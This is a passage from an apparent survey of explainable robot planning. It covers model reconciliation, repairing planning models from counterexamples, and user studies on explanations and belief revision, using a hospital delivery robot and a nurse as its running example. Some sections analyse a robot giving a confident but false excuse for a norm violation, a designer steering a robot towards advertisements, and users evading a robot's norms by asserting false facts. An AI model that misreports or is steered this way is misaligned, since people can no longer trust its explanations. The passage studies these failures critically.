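The robot keeps a queue of proposals and always sends one with the fewest corrections. It also remembers which corrections she has called redundant, so that it can leave them out of new proposals. Ho and Tran measure a plan's cost by its length. With violation cost instead, the first round in the hospital would go like this:

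1. The robot proposes crossing the ward, with no corrections.
2. The nurse replies with a better plan, which is to pick up the medicine, ride the lift and deliver the medicine.
3. The robot runs her plan through its own model, one action at a time, and keeps track of which fluents are true. The plan fails if an action doesn't exist, if a precondition is false when the robot needs it, or if the goal is still unmet at the end. Picking up the medicine works. Riding the lift requires a badge, which the robot has, and a working lift, which it doesn't have. The plan therefore fails at its second action.
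4. The robot looks for beliefs that would explain why she expected the plan to work. She may not know that riding the lift requires it to be working. Or she may know this and wrongly believe that the condition holds, either because of an earlier action in her plan or because of the initial state. Picking up the medicine has no effect on the lift, which leaves the initial state.
5. The robot adds three proposals to its queue: "Riding the lift requires a working lift", "The lift is out of order", and both together.

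The robot doesn't know which of these she needs, so it tries the single corrections first. When it proposes that the lift must be working, she replies that she knew that. When it proposes that the lift is out of order, she replies with a plan that uses the corridor. The robot traces that plan in the same way and keeps the lift correction in later proposals. They agree after four to six rounds, depending on the order in which the robot sends proposals of equal size.

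The final explanation is that the lift is out of order and the corridor is locked. The badge never comes up, because it isn't what stops her plan in the robot's model. In this case, the exchange avoids the misleading explanation even though the robot never learns what she believes about the badge.

Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 problems with six kinds of difference between the models, using a second program in place of the human. The exchanges took between one and seven rounds. The number of rounds is a poor measure of how much the observer has to take in, since one three-round exchange ended with 41 corrections. Planning took most of the running time. In the slowest exchange, planning by the robot and the simulated human took all but four of the 4,124 seconds.

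The method assumes that both sides are truthful, use the same vocabulary and understand each other perfectly. The simulated human also always found an optimal plan and identified exactly which corrections were new to it. A real nurse is more likely to say "You could have used the lift" than to list every action in a plan. After the fourth proposal, she may also agree without being convinced because she needs to get back to work.

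### Estimating beliefs with language models

A language model could make such conversations less rigid by inferring what someone believes from an ordinary question. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that doesn't require either the person or the robot to start with a correct model. Each uses semi-structured dialogue to find out what the other is missing.

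To evaluate it, they propose giving the person and the robot separate sets of facts, all true but possibly incomplete. Together, the two sets count as the ground truth. They would measure accuracy by the edit distance between the ground truth and the person's final model, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. They would also track how closely the person's model and the robot's agree during the dialogue.

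This would measure whether people end up with the right beliefs, not whether the language model guessed their beliefs correctly. A robot that recited everything it knew could get an excellent score without guessing anything. The design also omits false beliefs, such as the nurse's belief that the lift works. Besch and colleagues likewise scored their assistive robot's explanations against reference answers prepared for the test, not against what users said they believed.

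A more direct test would be to ask nurses which routes they think are open and which norms they think apply, and have the language model predict their answers from their complaints alone. If its probabilities proved reliable, they could serve as the values p(f) in an annotated model. The robot could then explain straight away when it was fairly sure what a nurse believed, and ask when it wasn't.

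## When the observer is right and the robot is wrong

So far, the nurse has been wrong about the lift. Suppose instead that a technician repaired it at noon and nobody told the robot. An hour later the robot crosses the ward, the nurse complains, and the robot replies that the lift is out of order and the back corridor is locked. This explanation passes every test in the earlier sections, but its claim about the lift is false. The robot could have delivered the medicine by lift without violating a norm.

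### A false excuse that passes every test

Suppose M^W is a model that matches the world. The lowest violation cost of any plan is V\*(M^R) = 1 in the robot's model but V\*(M^W) = 0 in the world. The tests for an explanation compare the robot's model with the observer's and don't use M^W, so they don't detect this error. Stability doesn't help either, because it only ensures that an explanation still holds when the observer learns more facts from the robot's model. The nurse will reject the robot's explanation as soon as she sees a porter step out of the lift.

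Her model isn't accurate either. The corridor is locked, the lift needs a badge, and the robot carries one, so three of her four beliefs are false. She is still right that the robot could have avoided a violation. If the robot replaced its model with hers, it would learn that the lift works, but it would also start driving to a locked corridor, so they have to settle each point separately.

The early literature mentions this problem only briefly. In *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019) let the robot assume that its model is correct. They argue in a footnote that a robot that knew otherwise would already have updated its model. They add that an explanation may lead to an "error report" if the robot's model turns out to be wrong. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) repeats the remark. Neither paper's definitions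 include a step for discovering the error.

The footnote is reasonable for errors the robot knows about, but a robot can also be unsure. The planning models used here record each fact as either true or false. If a robot thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has repaired the lift, it will record the lift as broken, plan accordingly, and tell the nurse that it is broken as if this were certain.

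Letting the observer reply doesn't remove the assumption that the robot's model is correct. In the dialogue method of Ho and Tran, the robot learns what the human believes but uses this only to choose better corrections to her model. Suppose the robot announces a route and she objects that one of the doors now needs a code. If the robot's model has no such precondition, the method treats the precondition in her model as something to remove.

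RADAR, a decision-support system described by Sreedharan and colleagues, gives the human more control. It helps a commander plan a response to a fire, and it may update its own model from outside sources. It gives the commander a minimally complete explanation of a plan, and the commander can approve or reject each part of the explanation separately. A nurse who could do the same might accept that the corridor is locked but reject the claim about the lift. *RADAR-X* (2020) also lets users name a foil and ask for a revised plan.

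### Three claims about avoidability

"I had no way to avoid a violation" can mean at least three things:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | If the lift worked from noon |
|---|---|---|
| No violation-free plan existed | A proof that the task was unsolvable, plus independent evidence for the facts in the proof, such as the lift's service log | False |
| None was known to me | The robot's model and planning record from the moment it chose | True |
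| None could have been known to me with reasonable checking | A record of the available checks, what each would have cost, and what it would have shown | False if the robot had time to try the lift |

The first claim is the strongest. If no violation-free plan existed, no amount of checking could have found one, and if none could have been found, the robot didn't know of one. Neither implication works in reverse. A robot that explains itself by model reconciliation seems to make the first claim, but its planner can establish only the second.

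To make even the second claim, the robot has to use the model it had when it chose, since it may have learned more by the time anyone complains. If its planner ran out of time, the robot can say only that it didn't find a violation-free plan.

The third claim depends on what counts as reasonable. One way to decide is to compare expected violation costs, using the earlier weights of 1 for the rest hour and 10 for the deadline. Crossing the ward without checking costs 1. If the robot tries the lift first, there is a 30% chance that it works and the violation cost is 0. Otherwise the robot has to cross the ward after all, with some probability q that the detour has made it late. The expected cost of checking first is therefore

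0.7 × (1 + 10q),

which is below 1 as long as q is less than about 4%. With nearly an hour left, the robot should have tried the lift. With ten minutes left, it would probably have been right not to, and the third claim might then be true even though the first was false.

The difference matters to the nurse because each claim calls for a different response. If the robot didn't know about the repair, someone should find out why it wasn't told. If it could easily have known, it should also check more often. How far people excuse a robot for such ignorance is a question for the experiments on blame.

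### What the nurse's report is worth

Suppose the robot gives 30% to the lift having been repaired, and the nurse says that she has just used it. She would say this with probability 0.9 if the lift works and 0.1 if it doesn't, perhaps because she has confused it with another lift. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lift works is now

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

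If the robot now insists that the lift is out of order, it will probably be wrong, but if it concedes at once, it still has about a one in five chance of being wrong. It should therefore check before doing either. In the meantime, it can truthfully say that it had the lift listed as out of order and is going to check.

The result depends on how reliable she is:

| Chance she says this if the lift works | Chance she says this if it doesn't | Probability that the lift works after her report |
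|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |

In the last row, she is as likely to say it when the lift is broken as when it works, so the robot learns nothing from her. How much the robot learns depends only on the ratio of the two chances. A nurse who rarely mentions lifts, but does so nine times as often when they work as when they are broken, is as informative as the nurse in the first row. The robot can improve the ratio by asking which lift she used.

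A second, equally reliable nurse who has ridden the lift herself would raise the probability from 79% to about 97%. If she is only repeating what the first nurse told her, it should stay at 79%.

The nurse's report also describes the lift as it is now, but the complaint is about the moment the robot chose its route. If the technician finished repairing the lift five minutes ago, after the robot had chosen, the nurse is right that the lift works but wrong that the robot could have used it. A timestamped service log would settle this, whereas a test ride would only show that the lift works now.

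### An assistive robot that users can correct

Besch and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, built a system that lets the user correct the robot after hearing its explanation. Their paper, accepted at the robotics conference ICRA 2026, concerns a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The robot offers actions one at a time, and the user steers it through each one with a joystick.

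Besides its world model of the current surroundings, the robot has a fixed database of the objects it knows and an action model. The action model lists which actions are available now and which are blocked, along with the preconditions that block them. Users ask questions such as "Why can you not grasp the apple?" A language model picks out the action and the object, then compares them with the robot's data in this order:

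1. If the object isn't in the database, the robot explains that it doesn't know such objects. A toy pineapple fails at this step.
2. If the action is available, the robot replies that it can do it after all.
3. If the object isn't in the world model, the robot explains that it can't currently see one. A user who asks about a purple mug gets this answer when the robot has located only a green one.
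4. If the action is blocked, the robot names the unmet precondition. If the action is neither available nor blocked, the robot says it hasn't learned it, as with cutting an apple.

The first mismatch counts as the robot's prediction of where the two models differ. This works because the question reveals part of the user's model. Someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup presumably thinks there is one within its reach.

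The user can then accept or dispute the explanation. If she says a supposedly missing object is there, a vision-language model, which processes images and text, searches the robot's camera image for it. If the model finds a match, it suggests how to move the wheelchair so that the robot's ordinary perception software gets a better view. If it finds no match, or moving doesn't help, the system adds the object to the world model anyway and prompts the user to drive the arm towards it to record its position.

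What Besch and colleagues call an arbitration module accepts the user's claim rather than deciding who is right. A vision-language model can help the robot detect what the user sees, but the user's claim prevails even when the model detects nothing. The vision-language model isn't used when the disagreement is about an unmet precondition. If the robot thinks the microwave is closed and the user says "But the microwave is open!", a language model matches her words to the corresponding fact and overwrites it. Users can't correct the robot's general knowledge this way, because teaching it a new object or skill often takes expert software.

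In the hospital, the nurse's objection, "But the lift works!", would count as a dispute about an unmet precondition. The robot would immediately record the lift as working, whether she had just used it or was guessing.

The researchers first tried the system on the real robot, giving the commands themselves in two sequences of household tasks. It answered every question correctly, and after they corrected it about a cup and a thermos, it offered to grasp both. They tested the vision-language step only in simulation.

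The larger test used a simulated copy of the robot and 40 episodes, each with an image, a world model, a user's question and a reference answer. The researchers ran every episode three times. One researcher and the language model that had produced the outputs each judged all 120. The two agreed closely (Cohen's κ = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the reported accuracy is the average of their verdicts. The same model did considerably worse on all three tasks when it answered from the image and some general context, without the robot's data.

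| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that an object is missing from the world model | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining an unmet precondition | 11 | 79% |
| Suggesting how to move to find a missing object | 16 | 78% |

Many of the errors about preconditions came from obscure names in the robot's data. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as an IKEA bag. A dictionary of such terms raised accuracy from 79% to 92%. But the researchers added it after inspecting the failures and then repeated the same test, so it may help less with new questions.

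These figures measure whether the robot reports its own data correctly and gives sensible directions. They don't include cases designed to show what happens when a user disputes something the robot has right. Besch and colleagues didn't run a user study, but they suggest one as future work.

In the framework of Moorman and colleagues, a dialogue can also begin without a complaint, when a person interrupts the robot or does something that contradicts its expectations. If the hospital robot saw the nurse walk out of a lift it had recorded as broken, it could ask her about the lift before choosing a route.

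### Repairing the model from a counterexample

If the robot is wrong about the current situation, changing one fact is enough. If it is wrong about what its actions require or do, it will make the same mistake again. Researchers who study model repair look for the smallest change to a planning model that makes it agree with known examples of plans that work or fail in reality.

Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) use both positive and negative plans in *Told You That Will Not Work*. A positive plan works in reality but fails in the flawed model, so the model is too strict. A negative plan works in the model but fails in reality, so the model is too permissive. Their method also requires knowing which action fails first in each negative plan.

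When the nurse says "You could have taken the lift", she offers a positive plan. If it works and violates no norm, it is enough to refute the claim that no violation-free plan existed. No number of negative plans can prove that claim.

A positive plan shows that the model contains an error, but often doesn't identify which part is wrong. Suppose the robot's model wrongly requires the lift to be empty, and the nurse has often watched robots share it with porters. A single change could make her plan work, either removing this precondition or giving an earlier action the effect of emptying the lift.

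The algorithm uses the hitting-set method from earlier, with repairs in place of corrections. Unlike before, some of the recorded sets apply only if a candidate already contains certain other repairs. For models without variables, the yes-or-no version of the problem is NP-complete. The problem is probably easier than finding a minimal explanation, because the repaired model only has to give the right result for the given plans.

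Lin and colleagues introduced random errors into 15 standard planning domains and compared their method, which uses both positive and negative plans, with an earlier one that uses only positive plans. Averaged over the domains, adding negative plans raised the share of errors fixed from about 26% to 44%. Individual repairs were no more accurate, as about 67% of them fixed a real error, compared with 70% for the earlier method. Lin and colleagues claim that their method had higher precision on this measure in more than half of the domains, but their table shows this in only five, with three ties. In three further domains with errors typical of robotics, the new method fixed every error, while the earlier one found no repair in two of the domains.

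So even when a repaired model fits every example, about a third of the repairs may change things that weren't wrong. The robot would do better to ask the nurse about a proposed repair ("Can I use the lift when someone else is in it?") than to adopt it just because it makes her plan work.

Model repair of this kind also can't correct a mistake about the lift that a technician fixed at noon, because it changes only the preconditions and effects of actions, and whether the lift works is part of the initial state. Given the nurse's plan, the repair might remove the precondition that the lift must work before anyone rides it, or add the lift's repair as an effect of picking up the medicine. The robot should rule out a mistake about the initial state before it changes its model of the actions.

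Other methods differ in the evidence they need. In *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot look for a minimal set of repairs that makes a model accept one example plan. A complaint usually provides about that much evidence. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher replace lists of plans with conditions in temporal logic. These conditions can cover infinitely many plans, such as every plan in which a robot with a badge rides a working lift.

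### When a designer closed the route

The robot's model can be accurate and still leave out the reason that matters. Suppose the lift really is broken, and the back corridor has an electronic lock that would open for the robot's badge if whoever set up the robot had put the badge on the access list. "The corridor is locked" is then true, and the robot had no plan that avoided the violation. But it would have had one if that person had listed the badge, and the nurse can't tell this from the explanation.

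In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) argue that explaining only the robot's reasons can hide the designer's. In their example, a robot has to reach a flag, and its designer wants it to pass advertisements on the way. The designer starts the robot facing left and places boxes to make the direct passage too narrow for it. The robot then takes the route past the advertisements simply because it is the best one left.

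Their explanations have a part about the robot and a part about the designer. The first is ordinary model reconciliation, for example, that the robot is wide and can't use narrow passages. The second adds what the user needs to know to see that every optimal plan now achieves the designer's goal, and then gives a counterfactual. The counterfactual is a set of facts under the designer's control that, if changed, would have allowed an optimal plan that doesn't achieve that goal. The algorithm searches for the smallest combination of all these pieces. A counterfactual doesn't always exist, for example if the goal was already met before the designer did anything.

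For a complaint about norms, the counterfactual could refer to violation cost: "If my badge had been on the list for the corridor, I could have used it and violated nothing." Caglar and colleagues don't consider norms, but adding them seems like a small change. The nurse would learn whom to ask about the lock, but not whether locking the robot out was a bad choice. It might have been an oversight, a way of saving money, or a sensible precaution against infection.

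The system needs a guess at the designer's goal and a list of the facts the designer controls. Caglar and colleagues expect designers to have reasons to hide both, so they suggest that an outside program working for the user produce the explanation. On 20 standard planning problems, the search took between 8 and 76 seconds on average, compared with under half a second for an ordinary minimally complete explanation. The designer's part added only one or two facts.

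The researchers also tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online. A third got no explanation, a third got only the robot's part, and a third got both parts. The participants chose routes for six robots. Their payment was fixed and each advertisement took a few seconds of their time, so the researchers counted a safe route without advertisements as the right choice.

| | No explanation | Robot's part | Both parts |
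|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trust in the designer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chose the ad-free route, two options | not stated | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Chose the ad-free route, three options | not stated | 35% | 9.2% |

People who knew what the designer wanted trusted the designer more and avoided the advertisements much less often. Some of their comments suggest that they took the designer's goal as part of their instructions. One said that choosing another route might mean "failing the brief". This suggests that disclosing a designer's choice may lead people to go along with it, even when the disclosure was meant to let them question it. But the instructions had asked only for a safe route, and only a few seconds were at stake, so this isn't evidence that people will accept a designer's goal when it harms them.

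### When the robot is right and gives way

A robot that accepts corrections can also lose true beliefs. If the lift is still broken and the nurse is thinking of a different lift, a robot that believes her will apologise for a violation it couldn't have avoided. It may also make a worse choice next time.

Suppose the robot hears her report at 13:50, with another delivery due at 14:00 and time to try only one route. Crossing the ward carries a penalty of 1. Taking the lift carries no penalty if it works, but if it doesn't, the medicine will be late, which carries a penalty of 10. With a 79% chance that the lift works, the expected penalty for trying it is about 2.1, so the robot should cross the ward even though it thinks she is probably right. It should try the lift only if the probability is above 90%. If the deadline had a higher priority instead of a greater weight, any chance of being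 late would rule out the lift.

If the robot overwrites the fact and records the lift as working, it will take the lift without considering the risk. Storing a probability, along with who made the report and when, would let the robot act on the report when little is at stake and ask for more evidence when a mistake would be serious. It could also restore the old belief if the report turned out to be wrong.

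The assistive arm has some protection against false corrections. A user who adds a missing object has to steer the arm towards it, which is hard to do if the object doesn't exist. If she is wrong about the microwave, she will probably notice when the arm reaches for it. The hospital robot has no such user beside it, and it may discover a mistake about the lift only after it is too late to take another route.

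Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review work on robots that learn from their own explanations. They propose that a robot should add an explanation to its knowledge after validating it by sharing it with people. But people's agreement is weak validation here. A nurse who didn't know about the repair would have agreed that the lift was out of order, and the robot would then have held its false belief more firmly. The review also quotes a definition of self-understanding as explicitly representing the gaps in one's knowledge. This robot could do that simply by recording when it last checked the lift.

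Some false corrections may be deliberate. Kasenberg and colleagues worried that malicious users might remove a robot's moral norms, and a designer could prevent this by locking the norms. But someone who wants the robot to cross the ward can get around the rest-hour norm without changing it, by saying that the patients have all moved out. If the robot believes this, crossing violates no norm in its model. The facts that decide whether a norm applies therefore need as much protection as the norm itself. The robot should check them directly or ask a second person before it updates its model.

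## Experiments on whether such explanations work for people

The algorithms in the earlier sections assume that someone who hears the right corrections will update her model exactly as the robot computed, plan in the new model, and see that the robot's choice made sense. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with disaster maps, a simulated Mars rover and everyday reasoning puzzles. None of these tasks involved a norm violation, so the results give evidence about whether people understand the explanations, but not about whether they would excuse the robot.

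### What people say when they play the robot

Chakraborti and colleagues published two studies in 2019 that used the same 12 maps of a building after a disaster. A robot inside the building knows where the rubble is, but a commander outside has an outdated map.

In the first study, students took the robot's role. Each saw the real map, marked with the robot's route, next to the teammate's map, which showed rubble in different places. By marking changes on the teammate's map, they had to convince the teammate that the route worked and that no better one existed. Five people misread the instructions, leaving 22. The researchers also asked ten of these to use as little information as possible. They then sorted the explanations from the study into the types defined earlier.

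The 12 people without this extra instruction mostly listed every difference between the maps. The 10 who received it mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Plan patches were rare in both groups.

The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, but the participants didn't, possibly because there were few differences to list and no time limit. The second group's results show that people can find a small sufficient set when asked, but not that they prefer one.

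Most participants agreed that map changes were necessary to explain the route, but they were less sure that map changes were sufficient, and many added written comments. The paper's summary nonetheless reports that they largely agreed on both. Their agreement about necessity is weak evidence, since the researchers had set up the task as marking changes on a map.

Some of the comments compared the route with a specific alternative, or compared costs. The hospital robot would make the same kind of comparison if it added that arriving late would have been worse than crossing the ward.

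Other participants left out corrections that the teammate could infer from watching the robot. If she sees it come out of a corridor she thought was blocked, she can work out that the rubble isn't there. This shortcut won't help much when someone thinks a violation was avoidable. For example, the nurse learns nothing about the lift by watching the robot cross the ward.

### Judging a route after an explanation

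In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on their own outdated map and had to decide whether it was the best route or just one that worked. They could also skip the map or ask for an explanation, which marked changes on the map. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting a route that didn't work, although every route in the study worked. High scorers could double their $10 payment.

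When the robot was following its own best route, people who asked got a minimally complete explanation, a full list of differences, or a variant of the plan patch. This variant showed that the robot's route worked and compared it with one route the commander might have expected. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both figures), that wasn't enough to prove the route was the best, so the correct answer was only that it worked.

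Chakraborti and colleagues report that the large majority of answers were right, including those given after incomplete explanations. The incomplete explanations are the most relevant to complaints about norms. People noticed that ruling out one alternative didn't show that the robot's route was the best. Similarly, a nurse who hears that the lift is broken may still ask about the corridor.

The results after complete explanations are less impressive, because someone who always answered "best" would have got all of those right. The study also had no comparison group that judged the same routes without access to explanations. Participants chose when to ask for an explanation, so those who received one may have differed from those who didn't.

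Participants who planned perfectly would ask for an explanation whenever the robot's route looked worse than another one on their own map, and never otherwise. The actual participants failed to ask in about 40% of the cases where the route looked worse, and asked in about a third of the cases where it was the best on their map. The threat of losing 400 points probably encouraged some of the unnecessary requests. In the 2018 preprint, Chakraborti and colleagues add that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other.

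A robot therefore can't infer from a nurse's silence that her model contains no violation-free plan. A question from her doesn't prove that she has a false belief either, since she may just find the plan hard to check.

Routes that matched the commander's expectations drew fewer requests, but the preprint reports a cost of 16 for them, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes.

Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. None of the robot's routes failed, so the extra trust did no harm. The study can't show whether explanations help people notice when a robot is wrong.

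### Explaining that no plan exists

Sreedharan and colleagues also ran a user study of how they explain that a task is unsolvable, which is by naming a subgoal the robot can't reach. In the study's tasks, the user had suggested part of a plan. They concluded that the results support the usefulness of such explanations.

For complaints about norms, the explanation would also have to stop people from believing that some plan nobody has mentioned would have avoided the violation. A direct test would give people either the corrections alone or the corrections with the unreachable subgoal, then ask how likely they think it is that such a plan existed.

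The evidence about abstraction is also indirect. In the 2018 survey about white lies, people judged whether a short, true summary was acceptable, but nobody checked what a listener would have understood from it.

### Giving each correction when it becomes relevant

*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) proposes spreading a robot's corrections out over the plan instead of giving them all at once.

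The method compares the robot's plan with the plan the observer expects and finds the first action where they differ. Just before that action, the robot makes the smallest set of corrections that brings the two plans into agreement up to that point. It repeats this until the observer expects the rest of the plan. A later correction could make an earlier action look wrong again, so in practice the robot works out all the corrections before it starts.

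There are two looser versions. In one, she only has to expect the robot's next action, which assumes that a busy person won't look back. In the other, her model may contain several equally good plans, and the robot stays silent as long as one of them begins the way its own plan does. To check this, a planner finds the best plan in her model and the best one that begins with the robot's actions. If they are equally good, the robot doesn't need to explain anything yet.

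The researchers tested the method with people recruited online, who supervised a simulated Mars rover and marked each of its 30 actions as questionable or not. The instructions deliberately left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Two of the actions were random, and participants were supposed to question those. Participants also had to solve three spatial puzzles to make the task more demanding.

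Of the 150 people recruited, 94 gave valid responses, meaning they caught both random actions. Each of the five groups of 30 lost 10 to 12 people, so the exclusions probably didn't favour any one method.

| | Corrections in total | Accuracy | Actions questioned (ideally 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split up at random | 5 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| All at once | 5 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Timed to match the plan so far | 6 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
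| Timed to match the next action | 5 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Timed to match any equally good plan | 3 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

People who received timed corrections questioned fewer of the rover's sensible actions and reported a lower mental workload. Splitting the corrections at random was worse than giving them all at once, so the benefit didn't come simply from hearing less at a time. The three timed versions did about equally well, even though one gave twice as many corrections as another. This suggests timing mattered more than the number of corrections, at least when the number was small.

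The version with only three corrections stops once the rover's plan is among the best in the observer's model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this, so it should have had at most three, but the one presented as minimal had five. The researchers probably used a stricter test for it, which required the planner to return exactly the rover's plan even when others were equally good. If so, people who heard everything at once were getting more than the shortest complete explanation.

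In the hospital, the robot would pick up the medicine without comment and give both corrections together at the ward door. Its plan first differs from the one the nurse expects when it enters the ward, and she has to know about both the lift and the corridor to understand why it does. She would hear the corrections before the violation, while she could still tell the robot that someone had repaired the lift.

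### Choosing the order

If a robot gives several corrections one after another, their order might affect how easy they are to follow. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak and colleagues assume that people revise the plan they expect after each correction, without waiting for the end. Each correction then takes some effort, depending on how it changes the listener's model from M to M′:

ρ(M, M′) = Σ_i θ_i · ψ_i(M, M′).

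Each ψ_i measures one kind of change, such as how many actions in her expected plan differ or how much its cost has changed, and θ_i is the weight of that measure. The researchers estimate the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people care about from their choices, in this case the order in which they explained things to someone else.

In the first experiment, participants guided a trapped person out of an office building after an earthquake by telling them about fires, blocked doors and other changes, one at a time. The method learned from 66 responses and then correctly predicted the order in 23 of 27 others (85%). People evidently agreed a good deal about the order, but some of that agreement may be common sense, such as mentioning a fire before a computer passcode.

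The researchers designed the second experiment to remove such differences in meaning. They set it in a damaged nuclear plant where up to seven locations might be dangerous, so every correction had the same form. After learning the weights from 21 people, they asked others to play the person inside the plant and find a safe route.

| Order of the corrections | People | Found the right route | Workload (lower is better) |
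|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from other people | 27 | 26 (96%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 48 | 41 (85%) | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 12 | 8 (67%) | 58.4 |

The researchers report that the difference in workload was statistically significant, but they give no test for accuracy. An accuracy gap as large as the one between the learned and random orders would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (Fisher's exact test). The gap between the learned order and the order by distance is less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02), but one of those groups had only 12 people. The researchers recruited 163 people and used 87 responses, and they don't explain why the groups were so unequal.

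The measures of how much the expected plan changed received large weights, which supports the idea that people replan as they listen. Whether people prefer small or large changes is less clear from the weights. The paper defines the best order as the one with the lowest total, but its algorithm picks the one with the highest. In one of the test scenarios, the learned order produced smoother changes in the expected plan than the other two orders.

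If smaller changes are easier to follow, the hospital robot should perhaps mention the corridor first. Suppose the nurse expects the robot to take the lift and thinks of the corridor as second best. If she heard about the lift first, she would switch to expecting the corridor and then the ward. If she heard about the corridor first, she would still expect the lift, and would switch only once, to the ward, after hearing about the lift. But starting with the corridor might sound evasive if she had asked about the lift, and this measure doesn't account for that.

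### Beliefs that participants had no reason to defend

In all these planning tasks, the researchers decided what participants would believe, either by giving them an incomplete or outdated map or by leaving facts out of the instructions. This is a sensible way to test an explanation separately from the robot's guess about what the observer believes. But the participants had held these beliefs for only minutes and had little reason to defend them. In the search-and-rescue game, they even knew that their map might be wrong. A nurse who used the lift at breakfast has her own evidence that it works, and may want more than the robot's word before she believes otherwise.

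The tasks also had little at stake beyond points, payment or an imaginary person's safety. Participants judged whether a route was efficient or an action made sense. People judging whether a robot should have disturbed sleeping patients may demand better evidence before they accept that it had no choice.

Some recent work relaxes one of these conditions. In the study by Caglar and colleagues, choosing a bad route had a small but real consequence, in the form of advertisements. Besch and colleagues used a real robot arm, but had no outside users.

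### How people revise their beliefs

The algorithms also assume that people change only the beliefs the robot corrects. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, tested how much people change when new information contradicts what they have heard. One of their problems goes like this:

- If people are worried, then they find it difficult to concentrate.
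- Alice was worried.
- In fact, Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate.

The participants were supposed to accept the last statement, so they had to give up or change one of the others. They could doubt that Alice was worried, or doubt the rule about worried people. Some problems had a second rule, such as "worried people have insomnia", and the new information contradicted one or both rules.

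In the first experiment, participants explained each contradiction in their own words. In the second, the researchers gave a new group an explanation, for example that people with effective coping strategies may still be able to concentrate, and said it came from a trustworthy source. They then asked participants whether they would keep, discard or alter each statement.

In both experiments, giving up the fact counted as a minimal revision. Changing the rule counted as non-minimal, on the grounds that a rule supports conclusions about many people, so dropping it loses more information. In the second experiment, changing more than two statements also counted as non-minimal.

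The third experiment replaced each general rule with several specific ones. For example, participants read that sugary orange juice gives Tom energy and gives Sarah energy, and likewise for cola. They then learned that the orange juice hadn't given Tom energy, and read the explanation that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. This time a revision was non-minimal if it changed more statements than were needed to remove the contradiction.

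| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Non-minimal revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Written by the participant | 416 of 499 (83.4%) |
| 2 | 60 | Supplied, general rules | 413 of 483 (85.5%) |
| 3 | 60 | Supplied, specific statements | 317 of 472 (67.2%) |

The paper's text gives 413 as the number of valid responses in the second experiment, but its table shows that 413 is the number of non-minimal responses. About a tenth of the responses in each experiment were too vague or inconsistent to classify.

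Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that people prefer revisions guided by explanations, even when these change more than necessary. The first two experiments support only part of this. The paper classifies changing only one rule as a non-minimal revision, although it acknowledges that a standard theory of belief revision would treat dropping the rule and dropping the fact as equally good. In the second experiment, the supplied explanation was also an exception to the rule, so participants who trusted it and altered the rule to allow for that exception were making the change that the explanation required.

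The third experiment is better evidence because it counts changes. When one change was enough, people made an average of 2.14 changes in problems with one type of rule and 2.87 in problems with two types. When two changes could be necessary, they made 3.81. But some of the extra changes were reasonable. If Tom has a metabolic disorder, cola may not give him energy either, so it makes sense to revise both statements about him. Revising the statements about Sarah would be harder to justify. The averages don't distinguish between these cases, so they don't show how often people made more changes than the explanation supported.

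*Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) reports two experiments that overlap with these. The first has the same 62 participants and the same result, 416 of 499, so it shouldn't count twice. The second also had 60 participants but used only the problems with two rules, and 289 of 313 revisions were non-minimal (92%). On the same types of problem, the 2025 paper reports 282 of 318 (89%). The 2025 paper doesn't explain whether the researchers repeated the experiment or reclassified the earlier responses, so the two papers may not provide independent support.

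### What the nurse may believe afterwards

Vasileiou and Yeoh propose measuring a revision by what a person believes after it, including the conclusions she draws. If Γ(B) is the set of basic facts that follow from her beliefs B, the amount of change between B and B′ is

D(B, B′) = |Γ(B) △ Γ(B′)| / |Γ(B) ∪ Γ(B′)|.

The numerator counts facts that follow from only one of the two sets of beliefs, and the denominator counts all the facts that follow from either.

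In their example, Alice believes that Charlie and Diana are both worried and therefore both have insomnia. She then learns that Charlie has a coping strategy and so doesn't have insomnia. If she changes her mind only about Charlie, three of the six facts differ, so D = 0.5. If she stops believing that worry causes insomnia at all, she also no longer concludes that Diana has insomnia, and D rises to about 0.67. The explanation is the same in both cases, so its length doesn't determine how much she changes her mind.

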